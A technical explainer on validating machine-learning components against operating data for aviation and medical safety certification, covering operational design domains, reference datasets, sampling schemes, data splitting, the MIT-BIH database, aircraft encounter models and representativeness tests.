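# Validating learned components against operating data for safety certification

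## What validation against operating data means

Validation against operating data is a way of judging whether a learned component is safe enough for a particular use. A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from instructions written by programmers. Examples include neural networks that find runways in camera images, detect pedestrians for a car's emergency brake, or mark suspect tissue on medical scans. The developer runs the component on a fixed collection of data that represents normal operation, counts the errors, and uses the count to estimate how often the component will err in service. The developer then submits this evidence to a certifying authority as part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

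### Why testing against requirements is not enough

In aviation, assurance of ordinary software starts from written requirements for what the system shall do. Engineers split each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can code them, and write tests for every requirement. They also trace the links between requirements, code and tests in both directions, and treat a requirement without a test, or code without a requirement, as a fault in the process. A single test can provide evidence about inputs it didn't try. Suppose a warning must sound when an aircraft descends below 500 feet with its wheels up. A pass at 400 feet is also good evidence about 300 feet, because both heights go through the same comparison in the code, and a reviewer can read that comparison.

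The developer of a learned runway finder can write the top requirement (for example, that it find the runway in at least 999 out of 1,000 approaches), but nobody can write the detailed requirements below it, because nobody knows how to list the arrangements of pixels that make up a runway. Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues explain in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* that learning algorithms infer the intended behaviour from data, without anyone specifying or programming it. The University of York's *Sufficiency of training data*, guidance for people who assure machine learning, treats the data as an encoding of the requirements. A gap in the data is therefore a gap in the specification, and a review of the requirements document will not find it.

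*Data Frequency Coverage Impact on AI Performance* (Lanus, Lee and colleagues) points out that many ordinary faults are deterministic, so a combination of inputs that triggers one need appear only once in the test set. A trained network with fixed weights also produces the same output every time for the same image. But a condition such as fog at night covers countless different images, and the network may handle most of them correctly and fail on the rest, so passing one test in fog at night is weak evidence that it will pass another.

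*Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) states that a certification framework built on requirements is unsuitable for systems built from data. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a milder position in Issue 2 of its concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It keeps the older requirements-based approach for the system as a whole and still calls for requirements-based tests of the trained model. EASA's position seems better, because an ordinary test can establish whether the model meets a requirement such as a limit on response time. However, these tests don't show whether the model will perform well on inputs that nobody tried.

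EASA asks for what it calls learning assurance. The developer has to show that the data are correct, complete and representative, that the training process was sound, and that the trained model generalises, meaning it performs adequately on unseen operational data. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the Swiss avionics company Daedalean, lays the work out as a W-shaped process. Conventional methods cover the system requirements at the two outer ends. The steps between them are data management, training, evaluation on data kept back from training, transfer to the aircraft's hardware, and an independent check that the developer used the data correctly throughout. All this is guidance so far. EASA's first formal proposal on the subject, NPA 2025-07 (Aviación al Día, *EASA publishes its first regulatory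 proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation*, 2025), went out for consultation in November 2025.

### The operational design domain and the operating distribution

A claim about performance in operation must specify the operating conditions it covers. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which the developer intends the component to work, specified as parameters, their ranges and the relations between them. For a camera-based component, the parameters might be visibility, time of day, runway surface, distance to the threshold, and sensor properties such as brightness and blur. The permitted range of one parameter can depend on the value of another. For example, the developer might allow a steep approach only in good visibility.

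Kaakai and colleagues give a simple example with two parameters, airspeed and altitude, for a learned component that operates during take-off. The specification allows speeds up to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet. There are too few take-offs from below sea level to train on, so the designers restrict the model to sea level and above. However, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Either the product excludes them, or the specification lacks a requirement that will be discovered only in service. Like any engineering document, the written ODD can be wrong, and a dataset built faithfully from it will contain the same mistake.

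An ODD defines which conditions can occur, and the operating distribution describes how often each condition and input occurs in real use. EASA's definition of the ODD includes both range and distribution, but it helps to separate them because a developer can usually specify the limits of the domain with more confidence than the frequencies inside it. The developer specifies those frequencies as the target distribution, which the data should follow. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) ranks the sources for this distribution in order of preference: real-world data if representative data exist, then simulation, then a physically motivated assumption such as a normal distribution, then expert knowledge or existing standards. If none of these is available, the developer flags the parameter as undefined.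 The lower the source is on this list, the less a match between the data and the target distribution shows about real operation.

### An invented runway detector

The runway detector in this example and all its figures are invented, although EASA and Daedalean have studied a real system for visual landing guidance. The detector uses camera images to report where the runway is during an approach. A miss is an approach in which the runway is in view but the detector fails to find it. The detector must have at most 1 miss in 1,000 approaches, averaged over operation. The ODD consists of four conditions that do not overlap. "Night" means a night without fog, and "fog" means all fog except the combination in the last row.

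| Condition (invented example) | Share of approaches | Miss rate | Misses per 10,000 approaches of all kinds | Share of all misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 80% | 1 in 10,000 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Night | 15% | 5 in 10,000 | 0.75 | 13% |
| Fog | 4.9% | 5 in 1,000 | 2.45 | 41% |
| Fog at night, wet runway | 0.1% | 1 in 5 | 2.00 | 33% |
| All approaches | 100% | 6.0 in 10,000 | 6.00 | 100% |

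The overall rate is the sum of each condition's share times its miss rate:

(0.80 × 0.0001) + (0.15 × 0.0005) + (0.049 × 0.005) + (0.001 × 0.2) = 0.0006

The invented detector comfortably meets its requirement. It also fails one time in five in a condition that makes up one approach in a thousand and accounts for a third of its misses. A requirement on average performance permits this. If the authority does not accept it, the developer can improve the detector in fog or narrow the ODD to exclude the combination. EASA allows an ODD narrower than the whole system's domain for this sort of reason. Narrowing the ODD does not keep the aircraft out of fog, though, so something else in the system has to recognise the condition and take over.

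### The reference dataset and why it stays apart from training

The developer estimates the miss rates in such a table from a reference dataset, which is a fixed, documented collection of operating data used as the standard for validating the component. Each item pairs an input, here the images from one approach, with the correct output.

EASA asks the developer to divide the data into training, validation and test sets. The developer fits the model to the training set and uses the validation set to tune choices such as the number of layers. The name "validation" can be confusing, because in machine learning this set is used during development. The developer then assesses the finished model on the test set, which serves as the reference dataset in a safety case. EASA wants the test set to share no data points with the other two and to have a degree of statistical independence from them, though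 it may tolerate some overlap for components of low criticality.

Test data are kept separate because a model can do well on its training data by fitting their quirks, including noise that will never recur, so its errors on those data understate its errors in use. The same thing happens more slowly when developers consult the test set repeatedly. Suppose twenty versions of the invented detector each have a true miss rate of 6 in 10,000, and their misses fall independently. On a test set of 10,000 approaches, each version will miss about six runways on average, but the luckiest will probably miss two or fewer. A developer who picks that version and reports its score would then understate the miss rate by a factor of at least three. For this reason, Cima and colleagues keep the test set out of the training loop and warn that evaluating several models on it without careful control can invalidate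 the guarantees. EASA adds that a developer who corrects the data or retrains the model after a poor result may need a new independent test set.

### Representativeness and coverage

EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable*, the report of a research project on approving machine learning, describes the aim as a complete and representative dataset that stands in for the target domain. Completeness and representativeness are separate properties. A dataset is representative when its data occur in the same proportions as in the operating distribution. It is complete, or has coverage, when it contains enough examples of every relevant condition or combination of conditions, regardless of how often each occurs in operation.

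Two datasets for the hypothetical detector each contain 2,000 approaches. The developer draws dataset A at random from a year of flights. It will contain about 1,600 approaches on clear days, 300 at night, 98 in fog and 2 in fog at night on a wet runway. Dataset A is representative, so the detector's overall miss rate on it is an unbiased estimate of the rate in use. The dataset's coverage is poor, because two approaches in fog at night on a wet runway are too few to expose a miss rate of one in five in these conditions. A detector with that miss rate would get both right with a probability of 64%. About one in seven datasets drawn this way would contain no such approach.

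For dataset B, the developer collects 500 approaches in each condition. The weakness in fog at night is now clear, with about 100 misses out of 500. But the average miss rate over the whole dataset is about 514 in 10,000, some 86 times the true operating rate, because fog at night makes up a quarter of the data but only a thousandth of real approaches. The developer can correct the average by weighting each condition's measured rate by its real share, as in the sum above. Those shares must come from another source, because dataset B contains no information about them.

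A certifying authority therefore has reason to ask for both, and EASA does. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) reports that EASA also wants evidence that no safety gaps exist within the ODD. This is harder to show than four filled rows in a table, because coverage is always relative to a list of parameters. Kaakai and colleagues use the word "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the description had one more parameter. Dataset B fills every row of the invented table but could still contain no approaches into low sun, because sun angle is not a parameter.

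Representativeness has a similar weakness. EASA's glossary compares the dataset with the actual inputs of the intended application, while Stefani and colleagues compare it with the distribution that the ODD prescribes. The two comparisons agree only if the prescribed distribution matches the actual inputs.

### From the sample to operation

The inference under all of this is short. Write P for the operating distribution and f for the component, with its weights fixed. Let the loss L(x, y) be 1 if f misses on input x with correct output y, and 0 if it does not. The error in use is the average loss over everything operation will bring:

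R = E[L(x, y)], with (x, y) drawn from P

The developer cannot compute R, but can compute the average loss on a sample of n items:

r = (L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ) / n

If the items are independent draws from P and f was fixed before the draw, then r equals R on average, and its typical deviation from R is √(R(1 − R)/n), which shrinks as n grows. For the invented detector, 10,000 randomly drawn approaches would produce 6 misses on average, with a typical deviation of about 2.4.

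Theory offers another route, which tries to bound the error in use from the training error and the complexity of the model. EASA discusses it under the name of generalisation bounds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between training error and operational error stays below

√( (d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N )

where N is the number of training items and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns a family of models can fit. Take d as one million, an illustrative figure and not a large one for a neural network. With a million training images the bound is about 0.83, which is close to useless for an error rate that cannot exceed 1. To bring it down to 0.001 the developer would need some 17 trillion images. EASA's own conclusion is that such bounds are often too loose for large models unless the amount of training data is unreasonable, and it points to bounds from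 the testing phase, which do not depend on the model's complexity but do need a large test set. That is why so much of the safety case comes to rest on the reference dataset.

The estimate is only as good as its conditions, and each of them can fail in its own way.

The number of items the sample needs grows roughly in inverse proportion to the failure rate at issue, so a very strict requirement can call for more data than anyone can collect. A sample can also be large overall but too small for particular conditions. Dataset A is large enough to support some conclusions about clear days but almost none about fog at night. A random sample will usually contain no examples of even rarer conditions.

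Independence fails most easily with video. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records 1,800 frames in one minute of approach, all with the same runway, weather and light. If the detector misses the runway in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next, so the 1,800 frames are equivalent to far fewer independent items, perhaps not many more than one. Counting frames as separate approaches makes the estimate look much more certain than it is. If frames from a single approach end up in both training and test data, the test also partly measures memory. Stefani and colleagues assume independence between datasets but do not test it, so a developer who uses their method has to establish it separately.

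The requirement that the items come from the operating distribution is the hardest to meet, and more data cannot make up for failing to meet it. If the sample comes from another distribution Q, r converges to the error under Q. If the collection flights for the hypothetical detector never encounter fog at night on a wet runway, the measured rate will approach 4.0 in 10,000 however many approaches the developer adds, but the true rate will still be 6.0. According to Cima and colleagues, guarantees on unseen data require inputs that fit the right distribution. Selective collection or an overlooked condition can prevent that fit from the start. The fit can also be lost after approval through distribution shift, a difference between the distribution at validation and the one in use, which occurs when the mix of inputs changes or when the correct output for a given input changes.

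## How a reference dataset is built

A developer builds a reference dataset in six steps: describe the domain, choose sources, sample from them, label the items, split them into training, validation and test sets, and document the result. Mistakes in the early steps do the most damage, because careful labelling cannot make up for missing data, such as a kind of runway that nobody filmed.

### Describing the domain and choosing sources

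Each item in the dataset needs a recorded value for every ODD parameter. If runway surface is a parameter, somebody has to note at the time whether the runway was wet, since the image may not show it. For the hypothetical runway detector, the developer would record the visibility, time of day and runway surface for each approach. The developer would also record the airport, aircraft and camera, which aren't in the hypothetical table of conditions but are needed to split the data.

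Every data source leaves something out. For *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) needed recordings of aircraft passing close to each other over the United States. One available feed covered only aircraft on filed instrument flight plans and gave their positions once a minute. They chose a direct feed from civil and military radars, which updated every 5 or 12 seconds and included aircraft without a flight plan, but lacked the aircraft-type information that another feed offered.

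### Three ways to sample

In simple random sampling, every approach in the chosen period has the same chance of selection. The developer needs a complete list of approaches to draw from and has to accept whatever the draw produces. Flights that an airline happened to film are not a random sample, however many there are. A random sample includes conditions that nobody thought to list, such as low sun, in roughly the proportion in which they occur.

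In stratified sampling, the developer sorts the approaches by condition, decides how many to take from each, and draws at random within each one. If condition h has share w_h of real operation, and the developer measures miss rate r_h on n_h approaches, the overall estimate and its typical deviation are

R̂ = Σ w_h · r_h

√( Σ w_h² · r_h(1 − r_h) / n_h )

where the deviation formula uses the true rates. For the invented detector, whose true miss rate is 6.0 in 10,000, the typical deviation is about 5.5 in 10,000 with dataset A (2,000 approaches drawn at random) and about 4.2 with dataset B (500 from each condition). Neither dataset fixes the overall rate well, but dataset B also measures the miss rate in fog at night on a wet runway to within about 2 percentage points.

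The weights have to be right, though. If the combination makes up 0.3% of approaches instead of 0.1%, and clear days are correspondingly rarer, the true miss rate is 10 in 10,000, exactly the limit in the requirement. A developer who uses the old weights would still report about 6 in 10,000.

Triggered collection saves data only when something unusual happens, for example when the hypothetical detector disagrees with satellite navigation or the pilot abandons the landing. It is the most efficient way to find failures, but it can't show how often they happen. Suppose the equipment watches 10,000 approaches and saves 40, of which 4 turn out to be misses. The 10% miss rate among the saved approaches is not an estimate of the miss rate in use. The data show that at least 4 misses occurred in 10,000 approaches, but a safety case needs an upper limit, and the data leave out any misses that did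 not set off the trigger. Saving a random sample of the other 9,960 approaches as well would help the developer estimate how many of those misses there were.

| Sampling scheme | What the developer must know | What the data can support later |
|---|---|---|
| Random | A complete list of operation to draw from | An unbiased overall failure rate, but little about rare conditions |
| Stratified with known weights | The same list sorted by condition, and each condition's real share | A rate for each condition, and an overall rate if the shares are right |
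| Triggered by unusual events | How much operation the trigger watched | Examples of failures and a minimum count |

### The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database

Real datasets often mix these schemes. The MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital, is a collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for testing programs that detect abnormal heart rhythms. *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes it as the first generally available set of standard recordings for this purpose. It dates from 1980, long before most such programs were learned components, but it is used to test learned ones too.

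The builders drew on over 4,000 long recordings that the hospital made between 1975 and 1979, about 60% of them from inpatients. According to PhysioNet, the online archive that hosts the database, they took 48 excerpts of slightly over 30 minutes each. They picked 23 with a table of random numbers, first choosing the tape and then the half-hour. They selected the other 25 by hand to include rare but clinically important rhythms that a small random sample would probably miss. They chose several of these 25 excerpts because they expected them to be difficult for detection programs.

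A simple program first labelled every heartbeat it found as normal. Two cardiologists then worked through separate paper copies of each recording, adding missed beats, deleting false ones and relabelling abnormal ones, and the team settled each disagreement by consensus. A checking program looked for inconsistencies and listed the ten longest and shortest gaps between beats in each recording, where a missed or false beat was most likely. By 2010 users and maintainers had found only 23 individual errors among about 109,000 beat labels, but they had also found that all the beats of one abnormal type in record 214 were originally labelled "normal". Such errors worry a certifier more than scattered ones because they affect a whole class of input.

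The database is one of five that developers must use under EC57, the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) standard for testing heart-rhythm algorithms in the United States. As Moody explains in *Evaluating ECG Analyzers*, the algorithm labels the beats in each recording, and a program compares its labels with the cardiologists', allowing the timing of a beat to differ by up to 150 milliseconds. EC57 specifies how to test an algorithm but does not set a minimum score for passing. In the 1998 edition, *Testing and reporting performance results of cardiac rhythm and ST segment measurement*, the AAMI committee described results on these databases as "uncertain indicators of performance in clinical settings". The current edition was published in 2012 and reaffirmed in 2020.

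The mixture of random and hand-picked recordings shows up in the score. Wang, in *Proposed New Requirements for Testing and Reporting Performance Results of Arrhythmia Detection*, works through the case of premature ventricular contractions (PVCs), early beats that start in the heart's lower chambers. Four of the 48 recordings include beats driven by a pacemaker. In the other 44, PVCs make up 7.0% of beats, or 319 an hour, and most monitored patients have far fewer. Several versions of a commercial algorithm reached a positive predictive value of 96% to 97% on these recordings, which means that about 97 in 100 of the beats they marked as PVCs really were PVCs. This value depends on how common the condition is. With sensitivity Se (the share of PVCs detected), specificity Sp (the share of other beats correctly left alone) and prevalence p,

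PPV = Se · p / ( Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p) )

For a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.8%, the formula gives a positive predictive value of 97% at the database's prevalence. Wang calculates 85% for a patient with 50 PVCs an hour, 53% at 10 an hour and 10% at one an hour. A patient has about 100,000 heartbeats a day, so at one PVC an hour the algorithm makes about 200 false detections a day and about 23 true ones.

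The formula corrects for the number of PVCs but not for the difficulty of the recordings. It takes sensitivity and specificity from the database, where about half the recordings were chosen because they were unusual or difficult. A developer can't reweight those 25 to their real share, as in a stratified sample, because nobody knows each one's chance of selection. The pooled score is therefore useful for comparing two algorithms but is a poor estimate of either one's error rate on a hospital ward. AAMI emphasizes results for each record, which lets a reader score the 23 randomly selected recordings alone. That gives a fair estimate for one hospital's recordings in the late 1970s, based on fewer than 12 hours of data.

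### Splitting by flight, site or patient

The 48 recordings come from 47 people, because records 201 and 202 are from the same man. Moody and Mark advise users to keep the two together when dividing the data. One published division puts them in different halves.

The same problem is much larger with video. If a developer shuffles all the frames from the invented detector's cameras and puts a fifth of them in the test set, nearly every approach will have frames in both the training and test sets, so the network can score well by memorizing a hangar or a row of trees beside the runway. The remedy is to keep each group of related data, such as all frames from one flight or all recordings from one patient, in the same set.

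The size of the groups depends on the claim. If the invented detector will serve only the airports in the dataset, splitting by flight may be enough, though flights on the same day at the same airport share weather and should probably be in the same group. If the developer wants to sell it for use at any airport, the test set needs airports absent from the training set. The equivalent step in medicine is to split by hospital instead of by patient. The MIT-BIH recordings all come from one hospital, so splitting them cannot show how an algorithm performs at another.

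Data from one patient can be used for both learning and scoring if the device would also learn from that patient in use. In the EC57 procedure, the first five minutes of each recording are a learning period and don't count towards the score. A bedside monitor likewise receives a patient's earlier beats before it assesses later ones.

Splitting by group uses up rare conditions quickly. Dataset A has only two approaches in fog at night on a wet runway, which can't supply training, validation and test sets. The developer therefore has to plan the split before collecting the data.

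### From radar recordings to simulated encounters

Sometimes no practical amount of recording captures enough of the events that matter. Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) explain in *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* that mid-air collisions and near misses are so rare that testers have to generalise from radar recordings and generate millions of test cases. Their encounter model, built at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, is a statistical description of how two aircraft come close to each other. Engineers draw simulated encounters from it to test collision-avoidance systems such as TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is too near. The research organisation MITRE built the first model of this kind in 1984, using 1,683 encounters from 12 radar sites.

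The Lincoln Laboratory team started from nine months of data from more than 120 radars. A coarse filter found 5,156,995 possible encounters, and checks on closeness and data quality reduced them to 943,386. The team then excluded pairs in which both aircraft were flying visually without air traffic control, because a separate model covers those. It also removed formation flights, parallel landings, and encounters in military and other special-use airspace, which left 411,867 encounters.

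Next they smoothed the radar tracks, interpolated them to one position per second, and described each encounter with sixteen variables, including altitude layer, airspace class, speeds, turn rates, and how far apart the aircraft were at their closest. They divided each variable into ranges and counted how often combinations of those ranges occurred. A table of every combination would have needed far more data than they had, so they used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables depend directly on which others, with a small table of counts for each variable.

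To produce a simulated encounter, the software draws an altitude layer, then a class of airspace given that layer, and so on through the network. A second network supplies the turns, climbs and descents from one second to the next. Testers then run the same encounter with and without the collision-avoidance system. The probability of drawing option k for a variable with r options is

(N_k + 1) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + N_r + r)

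where N_k is the number of recorded encounters with option k, under the conditions already drawn. The added 1 means that a combination the radars never recorded can still occur in simulation. For example, all 7,718 encounters between about 18,000 and 29,000 feet fell into one of the four airspace categories, and the software still assigns each of the other three a chance of 1 in 7,722. That chance comes from an assumption and not from any observation.

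The radar filter is a form of triggered collection, but the team applied it to the whole feed and knew how many hours the aircraft had flown. They could therefore estimate how often encounters happen. They give 0.021 per flight hour, or one in every 48 hours, although the counts they print work out nearer 0.022. The rate of near misses then follows from

rate of near misses = (probability that an encounter becomes a near miss) × (rate of encounters)

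where a near miss means a separation of less than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulation supplies the probability, and the radar data supply the rate.

Kochenderfer and colleagues also compared 10,000 simulated encounters with the recordings on features they had not built into the model. The two aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.46% of recorded encounters and 11.42% of simulated ones. Slow closures, in which the aircraft are already near each other 40 seconds before their closest point, made up 0.34% of the recordings and 0.56% of the simulations. The figures are close, and the team took this as evidence that the simulations were realistic. However, both gaps are more than three times the typical deviation for a sample of 10,000, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. The second gap matters because slow closures are known to make TCAS less effective.

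Simulating a million encounters adds no information about the airspace beyond what is in the recordings used to build the model. Those recordings run from December to August, so they include no autumn traffic. Some of the pilots had probably already responded to a TCAS warning. The team could not identify these cases in the radar data but expected them to matter little. Almost all the aircraft had pilots on board, and the team warns users to take special care before applying the model to unmanned aircraft. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *em overview* describes later models for unmanned aircraft and low-altitude airspace.

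### What cleaning can delete

Any large recording contains errors, and the developer has to remove some of them, but rare conditions can be mistaken for errors. Suppose the people labelling images for the invented detector cannot make out the runway in fog, and the developer discards all the fog approaches as unusable. Each deletion seems reasonable, but the remaining data have a miss rate of 1.6 in 10,000, about a quarter of the true rate.

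It is safer to delete impossible values than unlikely ones. The Lincoln Laboratory team removed radar points that implied a ground speed above 800 knots, which is almost certainly a tracking error for ordinary traffic. They also removed points that implied a climb or descent faster than 5,000 feet per minute, and set the same limit for the simulated aircraft. If an aircraft in trouble did descend faster than that, the filter removed the descent as noise, and no simulated encounter will include one. They also deleted all points less than 1,000 feet above the ground, noting that TCAS gives no instructions to climb or descend there. This is sensible for testing TCAS, but it makes the model unsuitable for testing a system meant to work below that height.

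The builders of the MIT-BIH database rejected a randomly chosen segment only if neither of its two signals was good enough for a human expert to analyse. Moody explains that throwing out noisy signals would probably bias the sample, because physical activity makes an ECG noisy and is also linked to the brief shortages of blood to the heart that some devices are meant to detect. Later exclusions can also bias the sample. Wang leaves out four recordings because they contain pacemaker beats. Three of them belong to the random group, which shrinks from 23 to 20 and no longer includes any patient with a paced rhythm.

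In EC57 testing, when a device stops analysing because the signal is poor, the evaluation software keeps a separate count of the beats the device misses. A developer building a dataset can likewise move doubtful items into a separate set, record the reason for each, and report the results with and without them.

### Deriving the domain from the data

Some developers have years of operating records but no adequate written operational design domain (ODD). In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) present a method for constructing the ODD from such records. The method treats each recorded condition as a point in a space with one dimension per parameter.

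The developer first merges points that lie closer together than the instruments can distinguish, so that a condition recorded a thousand times counts once. The points that remain are the anchor points. The developer keeps the number of merged records as evidence of coverage, but it has no effect on the shape of the domain, so the result describes the limits of the domain and not the operating distribution. Each anchor point xᵢ then gets a local affinity function, which equals 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance:

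αᵢ(x) = exp( −½ · Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² / vᵢₖ )

Here k runs over the parameters, and vᵢₖ is the square of the function's width along parameter k. The data determine the widths. An anchor point with close neighbours gets a wide function that bridges the gaps between them, and an isolated one gets a narrow function, because a single unusual record is weak evidence about the conditions around it. The overall affinity of a condition x combines all N anchor points:

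α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If a condition has affinity 0.6 with one anchor point, 0.5 with another and practically 0 with the rest, its overall affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

A condition counts as inside the ODD if its affinity reaches a threshold. To set the threshold, the developer holds back some of the recorded conditions, calculates their affinities, and picks a value that excludes no more than an agreed share of them, such as 10%. On average, the threshold will then exclude no more than that share of future conditions, provided they arise in the same way as the recorded ones. If the developer also has examples of conditions that are definitely outside the ODD, the method narrows the most influential functions near each example until the affinity there is below a set maximum.

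Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental collision-avoidance systems whose true domains they knew, one for vertical manoeuvres, with 622,110 anchor points, and one for horizontal manoeuvres, with 385,925. More than 99% of the test conditions that the method placed inside the domain belonged there. However, with the threshold set to exclude 10% of recorded conditions, it included only 59% of the test conditions inside the vertical system's domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's. Large parts of both domains were missing from the recordings, and the 10% limit applies only to conditions like those recorded.

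This makes the method circular as a basis for judging coverage. Conditions that nobody recorded fall outside the derived domain by construction, so the dataset will seem to cover its domain almost completely, whatever it lacks. If the collection flights for the invented detector never encountered fog at night on a wet runway, the derived domain will exclude that combination and nobody will notice the gap. The opposite error is also possible. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that unsafe conditions stay inside the domain if they appear in the recordings. When used for warnings in flight, the derived domain errs on the side of caution, because an unfamiliar condition gets a low affinity and the system can alert the crew.

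A declared operating limit avoids this circularity because it comes from outside the recordings, for example from the aircraft's manual, the planned routes or the physics of the sensor. The developer can compare the declared limit with the domain derived from the recordings. Conditions inside the declared limit but outside the derived domain are gaps, and the developer must either collect data there or tighten the limit. Conditions inside the derived domain but beyond the declared limit show that people operate the product in ways the specification doesn't allow, as with the heavy cargo aircraft that exceed Mach 0.4 on take-off. Christensen and colleagues accept part of this argument. They write that exclusions specified by experts are still necessary, and they offer the derived domain as one piece of evidence within a wider safety case. A declared limit reduces the problem of unrecorded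 conditions but doesn't remove it, because it can only include parameters that somebody thought of.

### Documenting the dataset

The documentation must let an outsider reconstruct every choice described so far, including the list the developer sampled from, the weights, the trigger, the deletions and how the groups were split. It must also identify the version of the dataset. When the maintainers of the MIT-BIH database moved one misplaced label in record 102 in 2018, they kept the old file under another name so that users can still reproduce earlier results.

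The German standards institute, DIN, has a specification for this work, DIN SPEC 92007, which covers general requirements for test datasets. The project's business plan is dated February 2025 (DIN, 2025), and DIN (2026) gives the contents of an English edition dated June 2026. The requirements fall into three groups. Content requirements cover relevance, representativeness, completeness, freedom from errors "to the best extent possible", ethics and privacy. Technical requirements cover machine-readable structure and metadata, for the whole dataset and for each item. Quality management requirements include version control, archiving, protection against tampering, and separation of the test data from the development of the AI system.

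The DIN specification also has a part on the operational design domain (ODD), with separate clauses for foreseeable operating conditions and for edge and corner cases. Foreseeable conditions include more than recorded ones, so a developer who derived the ODD entirely from past data would still have to consider what else could happen. The specification lists one clause on assessing a dataset's representativeness and another on assessing its errors and completeness.

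## How representativeness is tested

A test of representativeness compares the dataset with the developer's target distribution. The developer divides the range of each parameter into bins, works out what share of the data each bin should hold, and measures how much the actual shares differ. The calculation is easy, but choosing the target distribution and deciding how large a difference matters are harder.

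### Where the target distribution comes from

Stefani and colleagues rank four sources, of which only field data come from operation itself. Field data can be easier to collect than they sound, because the target needs only the frequency of each condition, not images. For the invented runway detector, an airline's flight records combined with airport weather reports would give the share of approaches in fog. The records should be separate from the dataset, since a target calculated from the dataset will match it automatically.

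A reference simulation is limited by the inputs used to build it. For example, the Lincoln Laboratory encounter model could supply a target distribution for a collision-avoidance system, but that distribution would leave out autumn traffic because the radar recordings used to build the model contain none.

Developers can derive the shape of the target distribution from a physical assumption about how the quantity behaves. When two aircraft approach each other in steady flight, the time to their closest point falls by one second every second. A recorder that samples at a fixed rate will therefore collect about as many values between 40 and 30 seconds as between 20 and 10, which justifies a uniform target. Expert judgement is a weaker basis for a target. Stefani and colleagues use it to assume that an aircraft's rate of climb or descent follows a normal distribution, because aircraft spend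 most of their time near steady rates and seldom reach extreme ones. They ask the developer to record the source and reasoning for every target, so that a reviewer can at least see which are assumptions.

A test against an assumed target shows only whether the data agree with the assumption. Suppose the developer of the invented detector assumes that 0.1% of approaches are made in fog at night to a wet runway, and collects 2,000 approaches, including exactly 2 of that kind. The data match the assumed share, and they would still match it if the real share were 0.3%. A failed test is also ambiguous, because either the data or the target may be wrong.

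The aviation guidance does not remove this problem. EASA anticipates that developers will show representativeness by checking whether the data follow the distribution prescribed for the input space. Cima and colleagues take the right distribution to be the one the developer identified from the requirements during development. A developer can therefore satisfy both with a carefully documented guess about that distribution.

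### The chi-squared test

EASA names the chi-squared test among the methods it expects for operating parameters. Let the dataset contain n items, let pᵢ be the share that the target assigns to bin i, and let Oᵢ be the number of items actually in that bin. The test statistic is

χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − n·pᵢ)² / (n·pᵢ)

Each term compares the observed count with the expected count n·pᵢ. If the items are independent draws from the target, χ² will usually be close to the number of bins minus one (the degrees of freedom). The developer rejects the match if a χ² at least this large would occur by chance less than, say, 5% of the time.

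Take another 2,000 approaches for the invented detector, with 1,640 on clear days, 270 at night, 89 in fog and 1 in fog at night on a wet runway. The target shares give expected counts of 1,600, 300, 98 and 2. The usual rule of thumb requires an expected count of at least 5 in every bin, and the last bin falls short, so the developer merges it with the other fog approaches. The statistic is then

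χ² = 40²/1,600 + 30²/300 + 10²/100 = 1 + 3 + 1 = 5.0

With three bins, the critical value at the 5% level is 5.99, and the dataset passes. But because the bins were merged, the test no longer checks the most dangerous condition separately. The developer would need at least 5,000 approaches to keep that condition in its own bin.

Whether a dataset passes also depends heavily on its size. If the developer collects 20,000 approaches in the same proportions, χ² rises to 50 and the dataset fails, although it is no less representative than before. With 200 approaches, χ² would be 0.5. A pass can therefore mean either that the data match the target or that the dataset is too small to show a mismatch. This gives a developer who only wants to pass a reason to collect less data.

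EASA and the avionics company Collins Aerospace met some of these problems in ForMuLA, a joint project on formal methods for learning assurance that reported in April 2023. Its example was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings for ground maintenance crews. According to Stefani and colleagues, the project compared the durations of individual flight regimes with the normal distributions prescribed in the ODD. It mainly used the chi-squared test, but also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov, Lilliefors and Anderson–Darling tests. The team found that a test could reject data that looked like a good match on a plot. Choosing a different significance level could change the result, but the developer would then have to justify that choice. Small or empty bins and a limited dataset also made the results less reliable.

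ForMuLA showed that a representativeness test can be part of an assurance process in aviation, but its example was easy because it tested one quantity at a time against a target distribution of known shape.

### Measuring the size of the difference

Two other measures estimate how large the mismatch is, instead of how confident the developer can be that one exists. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory. Let qᵢ = Oᵢ/n be the share of the data in bin i. Then

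D(P‖Q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

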